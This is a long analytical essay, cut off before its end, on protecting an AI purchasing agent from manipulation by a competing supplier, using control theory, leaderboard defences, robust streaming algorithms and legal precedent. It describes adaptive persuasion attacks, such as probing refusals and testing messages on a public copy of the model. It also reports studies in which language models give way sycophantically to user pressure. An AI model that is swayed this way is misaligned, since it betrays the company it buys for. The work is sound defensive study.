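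A purchasing agent's scores don't satisfy these conditions, because new messages can raise or lower them at any time. The conditions often fail in machines too. Morse (1995), in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching*, points out that noise makes the running error totals grow without limit. The usual remedy is to give old errors less weight over time, but the totals can then fall again, and the switching may never stop.

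Alhajri and Safonov also note that the margin slows the program's response and lets it find the lowest cost only to within h. They prove that the margin can sometimes be zero, roughly when every controller that differs much from the best one is also clearly worse. Near-ties then occur only between controllers that are almost the same, so the program settles down anyway. Two suppliers with nearly equal scores can be very different companies, so this exception doesn't cover them.

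Some engineers make the margin proportional to the lowest cost. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, let the program switch when the current cost is at least (1 + h) times the lowest. The units of the costs then don't matter, because multiplying every cost by 10 doesn't change any decision. *Supervisory Switching Control of an Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2017) applies the same rule to a robotic boat.

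A margin of 7% is about 5 points on supplier A's score of 71, but only about 2 points on a score of 30. If supplier B persuades the agent that no packaging firm is much good and both scores fall, a proportional margin shrinks with them, while a fixed margin stays at 5 points. However, somebody has to reset a fixed margin whenever the scoring scale changes.

Hespanha and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of switches. With m controllers and costs that (after suitable rescaling) only increase, it is

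1 + m + m × log(R) / log(1 + h)

where R is the final cost of any one controller divided by the lowest cost at the start. With two controllers and a tenfold increase, a 10% margin allows at most 51 switches and a 50% margin at most 14.

*Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) shows that a proportional margin keeps switching slow on average, even with noise. The number of switches in a period of length T is at most N₀ + T/τ, where τ is the average time between switches and N₀ allows for occasional bursts. If N₀ is 3 and τ is a week, there can be at most 13 switches in ten weeks, though several might come on the same day. In their system, τ is longer when the margin is wider and shorter when old errors fade faster.

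The proof covers any noise that stays within fixed bounds, including a disturbance someone chose deliberately. It guarantees that the machine remains stable, but not that the right controller is in charge at any given moment. An engineer can usually tolerate a few wrong switches if they are far enough apart, but B needs only one, at the moment the agent places the order.

A *dwell time* is the minimum time the program must keep a controller before switching again. In the formula above, a margin reduces p and a dwell time can reduce n. If an agent considers changing supplier only once a week, B's 20 attempts take 20 weeks.

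In Morse's version, the clock starts when the program switches. Once the period is over, the program keeps comparing controllers until it finds a better one. A purchasing agent that copied this would protect A only for the first week after choosing it. To limit the number of attempts, the agent would also have to restart the clock whenever it rejected a challenge.

A fixed period also applies however badly the current choice performs. Hespanha and colleagues object that a controller's performance may become unacceptable before the program is free to replace it. The same would happen if A stopped delivering on the second day of a week-long hold. If B won by manipulation, the hold would keep B in place. A dwell time can't replace the margin either, because with h = 0 a single comparison at the end of the week flips the decision 46% of the time. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that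 designers can combine the two.

### How often an agent can switch

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents that choose between controllers while a machine is running. The agent has a decision score, which in the supplier example would be B's score minus A's. The agent switches to one option when the score rises to h and back to the other when it falls to −h. The score has to move by 2h between switches, so if it can't change faster than M per hour, switches are at least 2h/M hours apart. If h is 5 points and M is 2 points per hour, the minimum gap is 5 hours.

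*Dynamics of symmetric dynamical systems with delayed switching* (2008) gives essentially the same limit as a count of switches, which is at most 1 plus the elapsed time divided by 2h/M. Without a margin, the number of switches may be infinite.

Errors in the score weaken the limit. Suppose the band is 10 points wide, from −5 to 5, and the score can be wrong by up to 3 points in either direction. The agent may switch when the real difference is only 2 and switch back when it is −2, so a real movement of 4 points is enough to reverse its choice. With errors of 5 points, the limit disappears, and B can cause errors that large if its messages are persuasive enough.

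Eslami and Yu also consider an agent that adjusts its controllers while it switches between them. If each controller on its own reduces a measure of the machine's deviation at a rate of 1 per hour, and each switch can double that measure, the average time between switches must be more than 0.69 hours (the natural logarithm of 2). If the adjustments halve that rate, the average must be more than 1.39 hours. Delays from reasoning and calls to outside tools have a similar effect, so a slower agent also has to switch less often.

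Eslami and Yu illustrate the danger with a rule that a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, proposed for choosing between two controllers. The rule had a single threshold of 0.55 and no hysteresis. Either controller alone would have kept the simulated machine stable, but they report that the agent switched rapidly between the two near the threshold and made the machine unstable. They didn't simulate the same rule with a margin, so only their proofs support adding one.

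Those proofs require the score to change smoothly and at a known maximum rate. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that such limits are hard to verify for language models and that their analysis doesn't cover mistakes in interpreting language. A purchasing agent's score can jump as soon as the agent reads a message, so M has no natural limit.

The company could cap how far the difference between the scores may move in a day. Suppose the cap is 1 point a day, the margin is 5, and A leads B by 71 to 70. B's messages could not cause a switch before the seventh day, however persuasive they were, and later switches would be at least ten days apart. The same wait until the seventh day would apply if B halved its price.

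## Attackers who learn from each refusal

The calculations so far assume that supplier B's attempts don't depend on the agent's replies. In practice, B can read each refusal and adjust its next message. Such an *adaptive attacker* may get much further than one that makes the same number of attempts without using the replies.

Computer scientists have proved that a margin can protect against adaptive attackers on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions and in programs that keep running statistics on a stream of data too long to store. Neither setting involves persuasion.

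### A leaderboard with a minimum step

Kaggle is a company that hosts prediction contests. In a typical contest, the organiser publishes test cases, such as photographs, and keeps the correct labels secret. Teams submit their guesses for the labels. The organiser scores each submission against some of the secret labels, shows each team's best score on a public leaderboard, and keeps the remaining labels for the final ranking.

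A team can submit many times and learn something about the secret labels from each score. Its leaderboard score may therefore rise even if its method gets no better at labelling new photographs.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed that the leaderboard should change only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a minimum step, η. The organiser handles each submission as follows:

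1. Calculate S, the share of the secret labels that the submission gets right.
2. If S is greater than R + η, where R is the score on display, replace R with S rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, leave R as it is.

This is the switching rule again, with R as the incumbent's score and η as the margin, except that the paper counts errors instead of correct labels, so lower scores are better. A team whose submission falls short sees its old score and doesn't learn how close it came.

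### Why the number of attempts matters so little

Every change raises R by at least η, and R can't exceed 1. If η is 0.05, a team's score can therefore change at most 20 times after its first submission, however many times the team submits.

The proof builds on this limit. Suppose the team has a fixed plan for choosing its next submission from the replies so far. The replies are then the only route by which information about the secret labels can reach the submissions. Anyone who knew the plan could write down, without seeing the labels, what the team would submit after each possible history of replies. The result is a complete list of the submissions the team could ever make. (If the plan involves chance, the argument applies separately to each way the chance events could turn out.)

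By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given submission's score on n secret labels differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). By the union bound, the probability that this happens to at least one submission on the list is at most that figure times the length of the list. This bound is useful only if the list is short enough to keep the product below 1.

With 1,000 submissions and a step of 0.05, there are about 5 × 10^41 possible histories, since a history records only when the score rose and to what level. If the organiser answered each submission with a yes or a no, with no limit on the number of yeses, there would be 2^1000 histories, or about 10^301. The chance of a misleading score falls exponentially as labels are added, so the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

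The table shows how many secret labels this argument requires to keep every score within 0.05 of the true accuracy with 95% probability. The score the Ladder displays is then within 0.10, because the step can add another 0.05.

| Submissions | All chosen in advance | Ladder with a step of 0.05 | Unlimited yes-or-no replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,100 | 21,000 | 139,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 50,000 | 139 million |

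If the number of submissions grows a thousandfold, the Ladder needs about 2.4 times as many labels, while a contest with unlimited replies needs a thousand times as many. The step therefore greatly reduces the number of labels needed to withstand adaptive attackers. But with 1,000 submissions, the Ladder still needs ten times as many labels as a contest in which teams choose everything in advance.

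The organiser must also choose the step. A smaller step makes the display more precise but allows more histories, which raises ε to roughly √(log(k)/(ηn)) for k submissions. The best compromise makes ε and η about equal, so that both, and the total error, are of order (log(k)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, which shows every score, an attacker can force an error of order √(k/n). Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises the Ladder's bound by a factor of 1.26, while the error an attacker can force on the ordinary leaderboard rises by a factor of about 32, unless it reaches its maximum first.

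Because the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, halving it takes eight times as many labels. Zheng (2015) points out in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* that an error of 0.01 would take about a million labels, more than most competitions have. Fewer labels may be enough, because Blum and Hardt proved only that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n).

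The Ladder's task is also easier than an ordinary leaderboard's, because it tracks only the best submission so far and gives no score for most of the others. It therefore avoids a limit found in earlier work, which showed, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient program can accurately score many more than n² submissions from an adaptive attacker.

### Attacks on the Ladder

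Blum and Hardt tested their rule with an attack they call boosting. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that get at least half the secret labels right, and takes a majority vote among them on each label. With 4,000 labels, a random guess scores 50%, give or take 0.8 percentage points, so each guess the attacker keeps is only slightly better than chance. The vote combines these small advantages, and by a normal approximation, 1,000 guesses produce a vote that matches about 61% of the labels. With 1,000 labels the attack is stronger, and in Zheng's experiment the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

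Blum and Hardt's experiment had 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The ordinary leaderboard gave the vote of random guesses a much better score than it deserved, since the vote did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Against the Ladder, they strengthened the attack by keeping only the guesses that had raised the displayed score. The result was still within the range that luck alone would produce among that many random guesses. The luckiest of 1,000, for example, would score about 52.6%. Each guess that raises the displayed score makes later guesses less likely to beat it, so the attacker gets very few useful replies.

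They also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, to see whether the Ladder would harm honest competitors. The rankings hardly changed. In the top ten of the final ranking, sixth and eighth place swapped, and on the public leaderboard the teams in fifth, sixth and seventh place changed order. None of these differences was statistically significant. The replay shows that the Ladder did little harm in this contest, but not how well it protects against overfitting, because little overfitting had occurred.

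Both experiments used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step. It compares the new submission with the previous best, label by label, and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. Blum and Hardt describe this test as a heuristic, and Zheng found a way to beat it. The attacker starts with a list of half 1s and half 0s, then swaps a single 1 with a single 0 in each new submission.

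The trick works because the difference in score between two nearly identical lists has a very small standard error. With 1,000 labels, two unrelated guesses differ on about half of them, and the required improvement is about 2.2 percentage points. Two lists that differ by one swap require only 0.14 points, and a lucky swap, which corrects two labels, gains 0.2. The attacker can therefore raise the score in tiny steps. A purchasing agent that based its margin on the estimated error of each comparison could have the same weakness. If B copied A's offer in every respect but one, the estimated error and the margin would both shrink, and a small push on the remaining point might be enough to make the agent switch to B.

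### What each change gives away

The Ladder limits the number of informative replies, but attackers can still use the ones they get. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues showed this in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016) with medical prediction problems, where the number of patients is often small. One simulation had 120 patients with 1,000 measurements each, and about a third of the patients supplied the leaderboard's data. The researchers shuffled the outcomes, so no measurement could really predict them.

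In the "step-forward" attack, the attacker builds 1,000 models, each using a single measurement, and submits them all. The last submission to raise the displayed score must contain a measurement that happens to fit the leaderboard's patients. The attacker keeps that measurement, pairs it with each of the other 999, submits those models, and again looks for the last rise. After ten rounds, or 9,955 submissions, the model's average squared error on the leaderboard was about 0.4. On new patients its error would be about 1, the same as predicting the average for everyone.

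This doesn't contradict the proof. With 40 patients and 10,000 submissions, (log(k)/n)^(1/3) is about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the proof guarantees almost nothing. The proof also assumes scores with a fixed range, but squared error has no upper limit. The attack does show that a margin can fail badly when the scores are based on little data. Stricter margins helped on real data from an Alzheimer's study, where the attack gained much less when a new model had to pass a test at the 1% significance level than at the 15% level.

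Chaibub Neto and colleagues also proposed adding noise to the displayed scores as a fix. The leaderboard repeatedly resamples its patients at random and shows the average score. With 10 resamples, the attacker could no longer reliably tell which submission had caused the last rise, but with 100 or 1,000, the average was so steady that the rise remained visible.

An attacker can average out the noise by submitting the same model many times. The researchers therefore recommend that organisers keep some limit on the number of submissions and reject any that are repeated or nearly identical. They also accept that any score useful to honest teams gives away some information.

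An attacker can also get around the Ladder by opening extra accounts. Zheng extended the proof to a participant with M accounts and found that the error bound grows to the order of (M log(k)/n)^(1/3). The bound still rises slowly with the number of submissions, but it rises much faster with the number of accounts. An attacker who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, so the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard.

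Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks isn't enough either. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who changes one label at a time and watches which account ranks higher. Each comparison reveals one correct label. The Ladder's rounding blocks this attack because two submissions that differ by one label usually tie.

### Published estimates that rarely change

The other setting is a program that reads a long stream of data and keeps a running estimate of some quantity, such as the number of different visitors to a website. Storing every visitor would take too much memory, so the program keeps a *sketch*, a small summary that depends on random numbers. The estimates are usually accurate when the incoming data doesn't depend on earlier estimates. But an attacker who sees every estimate can gradually learn about the random numbers and choose data that the sketch handles badly.

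*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) gave an attack of this kind on a classic sketch that estimates the sum of the squared item counts. The attacker could almost always force an error of more than 50% with a number of updates proportional to the sketch's size.

Their defence depends on the *flip number*, the largest number of times the true quantity can change by more than a set proportion. (Elsewhere, a flip means a change of decision.) A count of different visitors can only rise, so if it goes from one to a million, it can change by more than 10% only about 130 times, even if the stream contains billions of visits. An estimate that is allowed to be 10% out therefore rarely needs to change.

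In *sketch switching*, the program runs many copies of the sketch, each with its own random numbers, and one copy is active at a time. The program keeps publishing the same estimate until the active copy's estimate differs from it by more than half the permitted error. It then publishes the new estimate, retires that copy and activates the next.

While the published figure stays the same, the attacker learns nothing from it about the random numbers in the active copy. The attacker therefore sends the same inputs it would have sent to a machine that repeated that figure forever. Those inputs don't depend on the copy's random numbers, so the ordinary guarantee of accuracy applies to them. By the time the attacker sees a figure from the copy, the program has retired that copy.

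The program needs one copy for each change it might have to publish. The proof uses a tolerance eight times finer than the permitted error, so the visitor example requires about 1,100 copies. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also give a method that uses a single, very reliable copy and a union bound over all sequences of estimates the program could publish. The Ladder uses essentially the same argument.

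*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) surveys later work. For data that only accumulates, newer methods need almost no more memory than unprotected programs. Some methods run several copies of an algorithm and add noise when combining their answers, a technique from privacy research. This reduces the number of copies needed to roughly the square root of the flip number.

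The problem becomes much harder when quantities can fall as well as rise. An attacker can repeatedly add and remove the same visitor, so the count alternates between 0 and 1 and the flip number is as large as the number of messages. Methods based on the flip number then need far more memory. Woodruff and Zhou also report that attackers can defeat every small linear sketch, meaning one that stores only weighted sums of the data, and the best unprotected programs for such streams are of this type. Limiting how much the stream may delete keeps the flip number small and restores the protection.

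The survey also describes recent programs that withstand adaptive attackers on such streams using little memory, at least for some statistics. These programs store an approximation of the earlier data and correct it only when it leads to a clearly wrong estimate, rather than relying on the published figure changing rarely. Each correction brings the approximation closer to the actual data, so the number of corrections is limited, however often the true quantity rises and falls.

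### Where the proofs stop applying

A purchasing agent's scores can also go up and down, so the Ladder's limit on changes fails for it, as the limit on controller switches did. If scores could only rise, an agent that had chosen A at 71, with a margin of 5, could switch at most five times, at scores above 76, 81, 86, 91 and 96. But if B's praise of its own packaging raises B's score to 77, the agent switches to B, and if a complaint from A then lowers it to 65, the agent switches back. A and B can keep repeating these messages, and the margin doesn't limit how long the switching can continue.

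The company could copy the Ladder more closely and make every new supplier beat the highest score any supplier has ever had. That would restore the limit of five. But if B won the order with a score of 90 and then doubled its price, the agent would have to keep B until another supplier scored more than 95. A leaderboard can safely keep using an old score because the accuracy of a past submission never changes, whereas the value of a supplier's offer does.

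An even greater difference is that the attacker may be able to influence the scoring itself. The Ladder's proof treats a misleading score as the result of chance, because the secret labels stay the same whatever a team submits. Suppose instead that a team could persuade the organiser to mark 300 of its wrong answers as right. With 4,000 labels, its score would rise by 7.5 percentage points and clear a step of 5 points at the first attempt. The team wouldn't need to learn anything from earlier replies. Adding labels wouldn't help either, if the same argument also worked on the new ones.

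A push from B does the same to an agent's scores, so the bound on a misleading score applies to an agent only if something other than the margin stops the messages from changing how it scores.

Streaming programs only have to describe their data correctly, although they seem closer to persuasion because the attacker supplies that data. If an attacker sends a million fake visitors, the correct count is a million. An agent that counted B's testimonials perfectly would meet the same standard, but it could still be wrong about B if B had written them all.

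Sketch switching also depends on copies that fail independently. A company could run several copies of a language model and retire each one after it changes its decision. However, the copies would likely have the same weaknesses because they share the same training, so a message that persuaded one would probably persuade the next. Different models might fail more independently, but the proof requires independence by construction, and nobody can guarantee that for models trained on largely the same text.

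### What a refusal can teach

One part of the theory still applies despite these differences, because it concerns only what the attacker can learn. Suppose the agent sends exactly the same refusal every time until it switches. Even if B plans to adapt, after three refusals it has seen the same three replies whatever the agent's scores were, so its plan always leads to the same fourth message. B could therefore have written all its messages before sending the first. Over 20 attempts there are only 21 possible histories, since the agent either switches at one of the attempts or never does. If the agent also reports B's score to the nearest point, each message has 101 possible replies, and there are about 10^40 possible histories.

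This is true however persuasive the messages are. The refusals can't help B improve the list, but each message is no weaker, and a well-chosen list may still succeed.

That can matter a good deal, as a version of the step-forward attack shows. Suppose A has 71 and B has 70, the margin is 5, and the agent judges each message separately, starting from the original scores. B has ten sentences. Four of them raise its score by 2 points each, and the other six lower it by 2 each, much as some cues backfired in the experiments of Blandfort and colleagues. If the agent reports its scores, B can send the sentences one at a time and note which ones help. B then puts those four into its eleventh message, which raises its score to 78 if their effects add up, and the agent switches.

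With a fixed refusal, all ten single-sentence messages fail in the same way, so B can't tell the good sentences from the bad. Sending all ten together would lower its score by 4 points. Only one of the 1,023 possible combinations gets through, the one with exactly the right four sentences, because adding one bad sentence brings B's score back to 76, which isn't enough.

Language-model agents tend to reveal much more than this. If an agent replies that B's price is attractive but its delivery times remain a concern, B learns what to write about next. An honest supplier needs the same information to improve its offer, so a fixed refusal harms honest suppliers, just as a less informative leaderboard harms honest teams. The company could reduce that harm by giving its reasons once the order is final, when B can use them only for the next contract.

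A fixed refusal also protects only against what B learns from this agent. If other buyers use the same language model, B can learn from their replies, much as Zheng's attacker learns from extra accounts. If the model is on sale to the public, B can set up its own purchasing agent, read every score it produces, test messages on it for as long as it likes, and then send the company only the one that worked best.

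## Which new considerations may reopen a decision

The margin alone doesn't stop supplier B's messages from changing how a purchasing agent scores suppliers. The agent could also use a *reopening test*, a rule for which new considerations it weighs against the incumbent. The margin then applies only to considerations that pass the test. Courts have long used rules of this kind because people who dislike a settled decision keep finding reasons to reopen it.

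### How courts treat their own earlier decisions

*Stare decisis* is the principle that courts should stand by their earlier decisions, called precedents. A lawyer who wants to escape a precedent can try to *distinguish* it by showing that the new case differs from the old one in a way that matters. The precedent then stays in force but doesn't cover the new case. The lawyer can also ask the court to *overrule* the precedent, which means giving up the rule. Overruling requires much more than a difference in the facts, and a lower court can't overrule a higher one.

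The US Supreme Court's *Kimble et al. v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015) shows how much more. Stephen Kimble had patented a toy that shoots foam string from the palm, as Spider-Man shoots webs. Marvel's corporate predecessor bought the patent for about half a million dollars plus a 3% royalty on future sales, with no end date. Marvel then came across *Brulotte v. Thys* (1964), which held that a patent holder can't collect royalties for use of an invention after its patent expires. Marvel asked the courts to rule that it could stop paying when Kimble's patent expired in 2010, and Kimble asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Brulotte*.

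Kimble might have tried to distinguish *Brulotte* instead, because he had sold his patent outright, whereas the inventor in *Brulotte* had kept his patents and licensed his machine to farmers. Nobody in the case argued that this difference mattered. It does matter, for example, whether a licence covers a trade secret as well as a patent. If it does, the parties can agree on a 5% royalty while the patent lasts and 4% afterwards for the secret alone.

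Kimble argued mainly that *Brulotte* rested on bad economics. Six of the nine justices saw no error in his economics but still refused to overrule the decision. They required a "special justification" beyond the belief that the earlier decision was wrong. They reasoned that stare decisis would otherwise have no effect, because correct decisions don't need its support.

The justices could have been persuaded to overrule *Brulotte* if later laws or rulings had removed its basis, or if courts had found its rule unworkable, but neither had happened. Patent rights still ended after a fixed number of years, and the rule was easy to apply. Kimble also pointed to no new studies or advances in economic theory. On his account, the 1964 Court had all the information it needed and decided wrongly.

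The justices also gave weight to reliance. They didn't know whether many businesses had written contracts with *Brulotte* in mind, but they counted the possibility in favour of the precedent. They also reasoned that Congress could change the rule if it was bad.

Half a century after *Brulotte*, the justices disagreed about why the 1964 Court had decided the case as it did. The three dissenters thought *Brulotte* rested on an economic theory that scholars had since refuted. The majority thought it rested on the simpler idea that all the benefits of a patent end when the patent does, so a mistake about economics would not undermine the decision.

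In *Precedent* (1987), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a judge who follows an earlier decision because its reasoning is convincing isn't really following precedent, since they would have reached the same result anyway. Precedent makes a difference only when the judge would otherwise decide differently. His arguments for accepting that constraint include treating like cases alike, letting people predict what courts will do, and sparing judges from working out every question again. Accepting it also means that courts sometimes knowingly give a worse answer.

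Predictability and equal treatment matter less for a purchasing agent than for a court. Another benefit that the justices mentioned in *Kimble* matters more: people have less reason to keep challenging settled questions if courts rarely reopen them. Likewise, a supplier has less reason to send sales talk if it knows the agent won't weigh it.

### Changing the method without reopening the decisions

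A court may also conclude that the method behind many earlier decisions was wrong. From 1984, the *Chevron* precedent required American judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court (2024) overruled *Chevron* and told judges to interpret such laws themselves.

The Court did not reopen cases already decided under the old method, so earlier rulings that had used *Chevron* to find a regulation lawful still stood. The use of *Chevron* was not a special justification for overruling them, because pointing to the method is only another way of arguing that a case was wrongly decided.

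The same separation would help a purchasing agent. When B asked whether the agent had given enough weight to flexibility, B was criticising the agent's method. The criticism might be fair, and the company might decide to give flexibility more weight in future. But if every change of method reopened the current order, B could win the order by arguing about weights, without saying anything new about its packaging.

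*Loper Bright* also gives some support to critics of the Court who say that judges apply the reasons for overruling selectively, relying on them when they dislike a precedent and playing them down when they want to keep it. In *Kimble*, the Supreme Court left *Brulotte* alone partly because Congress could correct any mistake, but in *Loper Bright* it saw no reason to "wait helplessly for Congress". Poor reasoning wasn't enough to overrule *Brulotte*, yet the quality of the reasoning came first among the factors that the Court counted against *Chevron*.

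The two cases did differ. The Court found *Chevron* unworkable because judges couldn't agree on when a law was ambiguous, and it thought that nobody could reasonably rely on a rule it had revised so often. But of the five justices who took part in both cases, Roberts, Thomas and Alito voted to overrule both precedents, while Kagan and Sotomayor voted to keep both. Two cases can't settle the matter, but the votes fit the suspicion that the result depends more on who applies the factors than on the factors.

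A language model could misuse a list of factors in the same way. If a message had already made it favour B, it could conclude that the factors supported reopening the decision. A test for an agent should therefore use questions whose answers somebody else could check, as far as possible.

### The test step by step

An agent could apply the legal model as follows:

1. When it makes a decision, it records both offers, the facts it relied on, the source of each fact, and the weights it gave to price, quality and delivery.
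2. When a message arrives, it lists the claims in the message and compares each with the record. A claim goes further only if it states a fact that is missing from the record and bears on one of the recorded reasons. Repetition, a new way of describing a known fact, and an appeal to somebody's authority all stop here.
3. It checks the new fact with a source that the sender doesn't control. If several sources support the fact, it checks whether they all got it from the same place.
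4. It looks for the same information about the incumbent.
5. It scores both offers together, using the record and the checked facts but not the wording of the message, and then applies the margin.

A record like the one in the first step would have helped the justices in *Kimble*. An agent with such a record can tell whether a new fact undermines something its decision depended on. If delivery times played no part in choosing A, news about them is no reason to reconsider.

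The second step resembles the legal difference between distinguishing a precedent and overruling it. A new fact can lead the agent to a different choice while its weights stay the same, which is like distinguishing. Changing the weights is more like overruling, and a company could reserve that for its own staff, as the legal system reserves it for higher courts.

Suppose A has 71 points, B has 70, and the switching margin is 5. B then improves its first message, writing that leading manufacturers prefer its packaging and that modern buyers value flexibility above all. If the agent scored the offers again, B would get 78 and win. The agent first applies the test to both claims. The first appeals to unnamed manufacturers. (Dutta and Moharir's judges often gave way to a similar claim about unnamed experts.) The second concerns how the criteria are weighted. Neither adds a fact, so the agent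 doesn't score the offers again, and A keeps the order.

Now suppose B writes that an independent laboratory tested its boxes and found that they held 20 kg, more than the 15 kg promised in its offer. That is a new fact, and it bears on quality. The agent gets the report from the laboratory, not from B, and confirms that B didn't pay for the test. The report also covers A's boxes, which held exactly what A had promised. The agent scores both offers again and gives A 71 and B 78. The gap of 7 points exceeds the margin, so the agent switches.

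If A's boxes had also done better than promised, A's score might have risen to 75. The gap would then have been only 3 points, and the agent would have kept A. An agent that had updated only B's score would have compared 78 with 71 and switched to B because of a test that both suppliers had passed.

Some facts, such as a price cut by B, need a different check because B is the only source. A binding written offer is enough, since B then has to honour it.

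B can still choose which true facts to send. It could commission ten laboratory tests, publish the best result and withhold the other nine. An agent that looks for the same information about A won't discover the withheld results. The reopening test therefore reduces B's influence without eliminating it, because B must find or produce a fact that survives a check, which is usually harder than writing another paragraph of praise.

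### Whether language models can apply it

If a language model carries out these steps, the message could also persuade it that an old claim is new, or distort the scores in the last step. Three sets of experiments are relevant to this risk, although none required models to separate new facts from other claims.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether a model judges the same argument differently when it comes from a user. They gave multiple-choice questions to eight older models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. For each model, they collected questions that another model had answered differently. The original answer was right in about half of these cases, and the other model's answer was right in the rest.

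The original model then saw the other answer with its full reasoning. Either a user presented it as a reply in the same conversation, or the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one. In further versions, the user gave the other answer without reasoning. The table shows how often the eight models adopted the other answer, on average.

| How the model saw the other answer | When its own answer was right | When its own answer was wrong |
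|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 31% | 56% |
| In conversation, with reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| In conversation, answer only, neutral wording | 16% | 32% |
| In conversation, "The answer should be" and a letter | 76% | 93% |

All the models except GPT-4o mini gave way more often in conversation than in side-by-side comparisons (seven of eight). This supports the last step of the test, where the agent scores both offers together and doesn't reply to B's message.

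The last two rows support the second step. In both, the user suggested a letter without giving a reason. The blunt sentence changed about 85% of all answers, and the neutral version changed 24%. The neutral version also asked the model to consider its earlier analysis, which may explain part of the difference. A rule that stops bare assertions would have blocked both, if the model could recognise them.

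The models also responded to the quality of arguments. In a sample of 319 exchanges, a separate model scored the reasoning on each side out of 25. When the challenger won, its reasoning scored 0.9 points higher on average, and when it lost, the original reasoning scored 2.6 points higher. The gaps varied widely between exchanges, and a better-written argument can still be wrong.

Comparing options side by side also has weaknesses. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 model set-ups as judges in 15 real legal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. They chose cases that had divided the original judges, so that neither side was obviously right. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for both sides. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different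 models, and decided which side should win.

Every advocate argued for each side equally often on average, so each would have won about half its cases if only the merits had counted. The better advocates won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 90% of cases. An agent that reads two suppliers' descriptions side by side may likewise favour B because B describes its packaging more skilfully than A does, which is a reason to score the checked facts and leave out the suppliers' own wording.

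Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the two sides, which changed between 11% of decisions (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 58% (GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning). GPT-5 nano seems to have been deciding partly at random, although it had looked like one of the judges least affected by skilful advocates. A purchasing agent could score the offers in both orders and switch only if B clears the margin each time.

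In another experiment, the judges first decided each case from the facts alone and then read a single argument for the opposite side. Sometimes they also saw their own first decision, as they would in a conversation. The effect of seeing it varied widely:

| Judge | Changed its decision after the argument alone | Changed it when also shown its first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11% | 55% |
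| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 74% | 46% |

GPT-5.1 and the DeepSeek model became more likely to stick to their earlier decision, but the Claude models gave way far more often, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to training that rewards models for being helpful to the user. Showing a model the record from the first step of the test as its own past choice could therefore backfire. It seems safer to use the record to check claims, and to score the offers without telling the model which supplier is the incumbent.

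Suttle and Lillis also tried to separate legal content from style. An advocate given a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case beat the same model without the summary in all eight comparisons, so content played some part, though most of the gains were small. But the judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of the pairs, so they don't provide a firm standard either.

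*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared eight models with people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters mark the replies that change their minds. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not, and asked the models whether each reply would change the poster's mind. The models' agreement with the posters was only slightly better than chance, from 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5.5 scored highest.

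People were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words that the original post had not, a rough sign of new content. The models were less likely to predict a change in that case. They also gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience. A reopening test has to do nearly the opposite, admitting new facts and rejecting appeals to authority. A model that relied on its own sense of what is convincing would therefore probably apply the test badly.

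A reply can change somebody's mind and still be wrong, so these results don't show that the models judged worse than people. People on the forum may also have liked new vocabulary for reasons unrelated to facts.

Chen and colleagues first had eight models play the part of the author, then asked them to predict the author's reaction as outside observers, which made all eight harder to persuade. The share of all judgments in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly predicted a change of mind fell from 38% to 9%, but the share in which it missed a real change rose from 8% to 38%. Predicted persuasion also fell more for replies that used logic or evidence than for those that relied only on emotion or credibility. Telling an agent to judge B's message as a detached observer might therefore make it harder to persuade without making it better at recognising good reasons.

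The moral-advice experiments of Tennant and colleagues are more encouraging, because the models changed their advice in response to relevant new facts but not to talk about the weather. However, skilful sales talk is much harder to distinguish from evidence than talk about the weather is. A company could test its own agent with messages of each kind, counting how often it rejects new facts and how often it accepts empty praise.

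### Old facts understood for the first time

The most serious objection to the test is that a good reason need not contain a new fact. Suppose A's boxes hold 10 kg and the company ships products weighing 14 kg. Both numbers were in the record when the agent chose A, but the agent did not compare them. B now points out the problem without adding anything to the record. Under a strict test, the agent would ignore B's message and keep using A's boxes, which would break.

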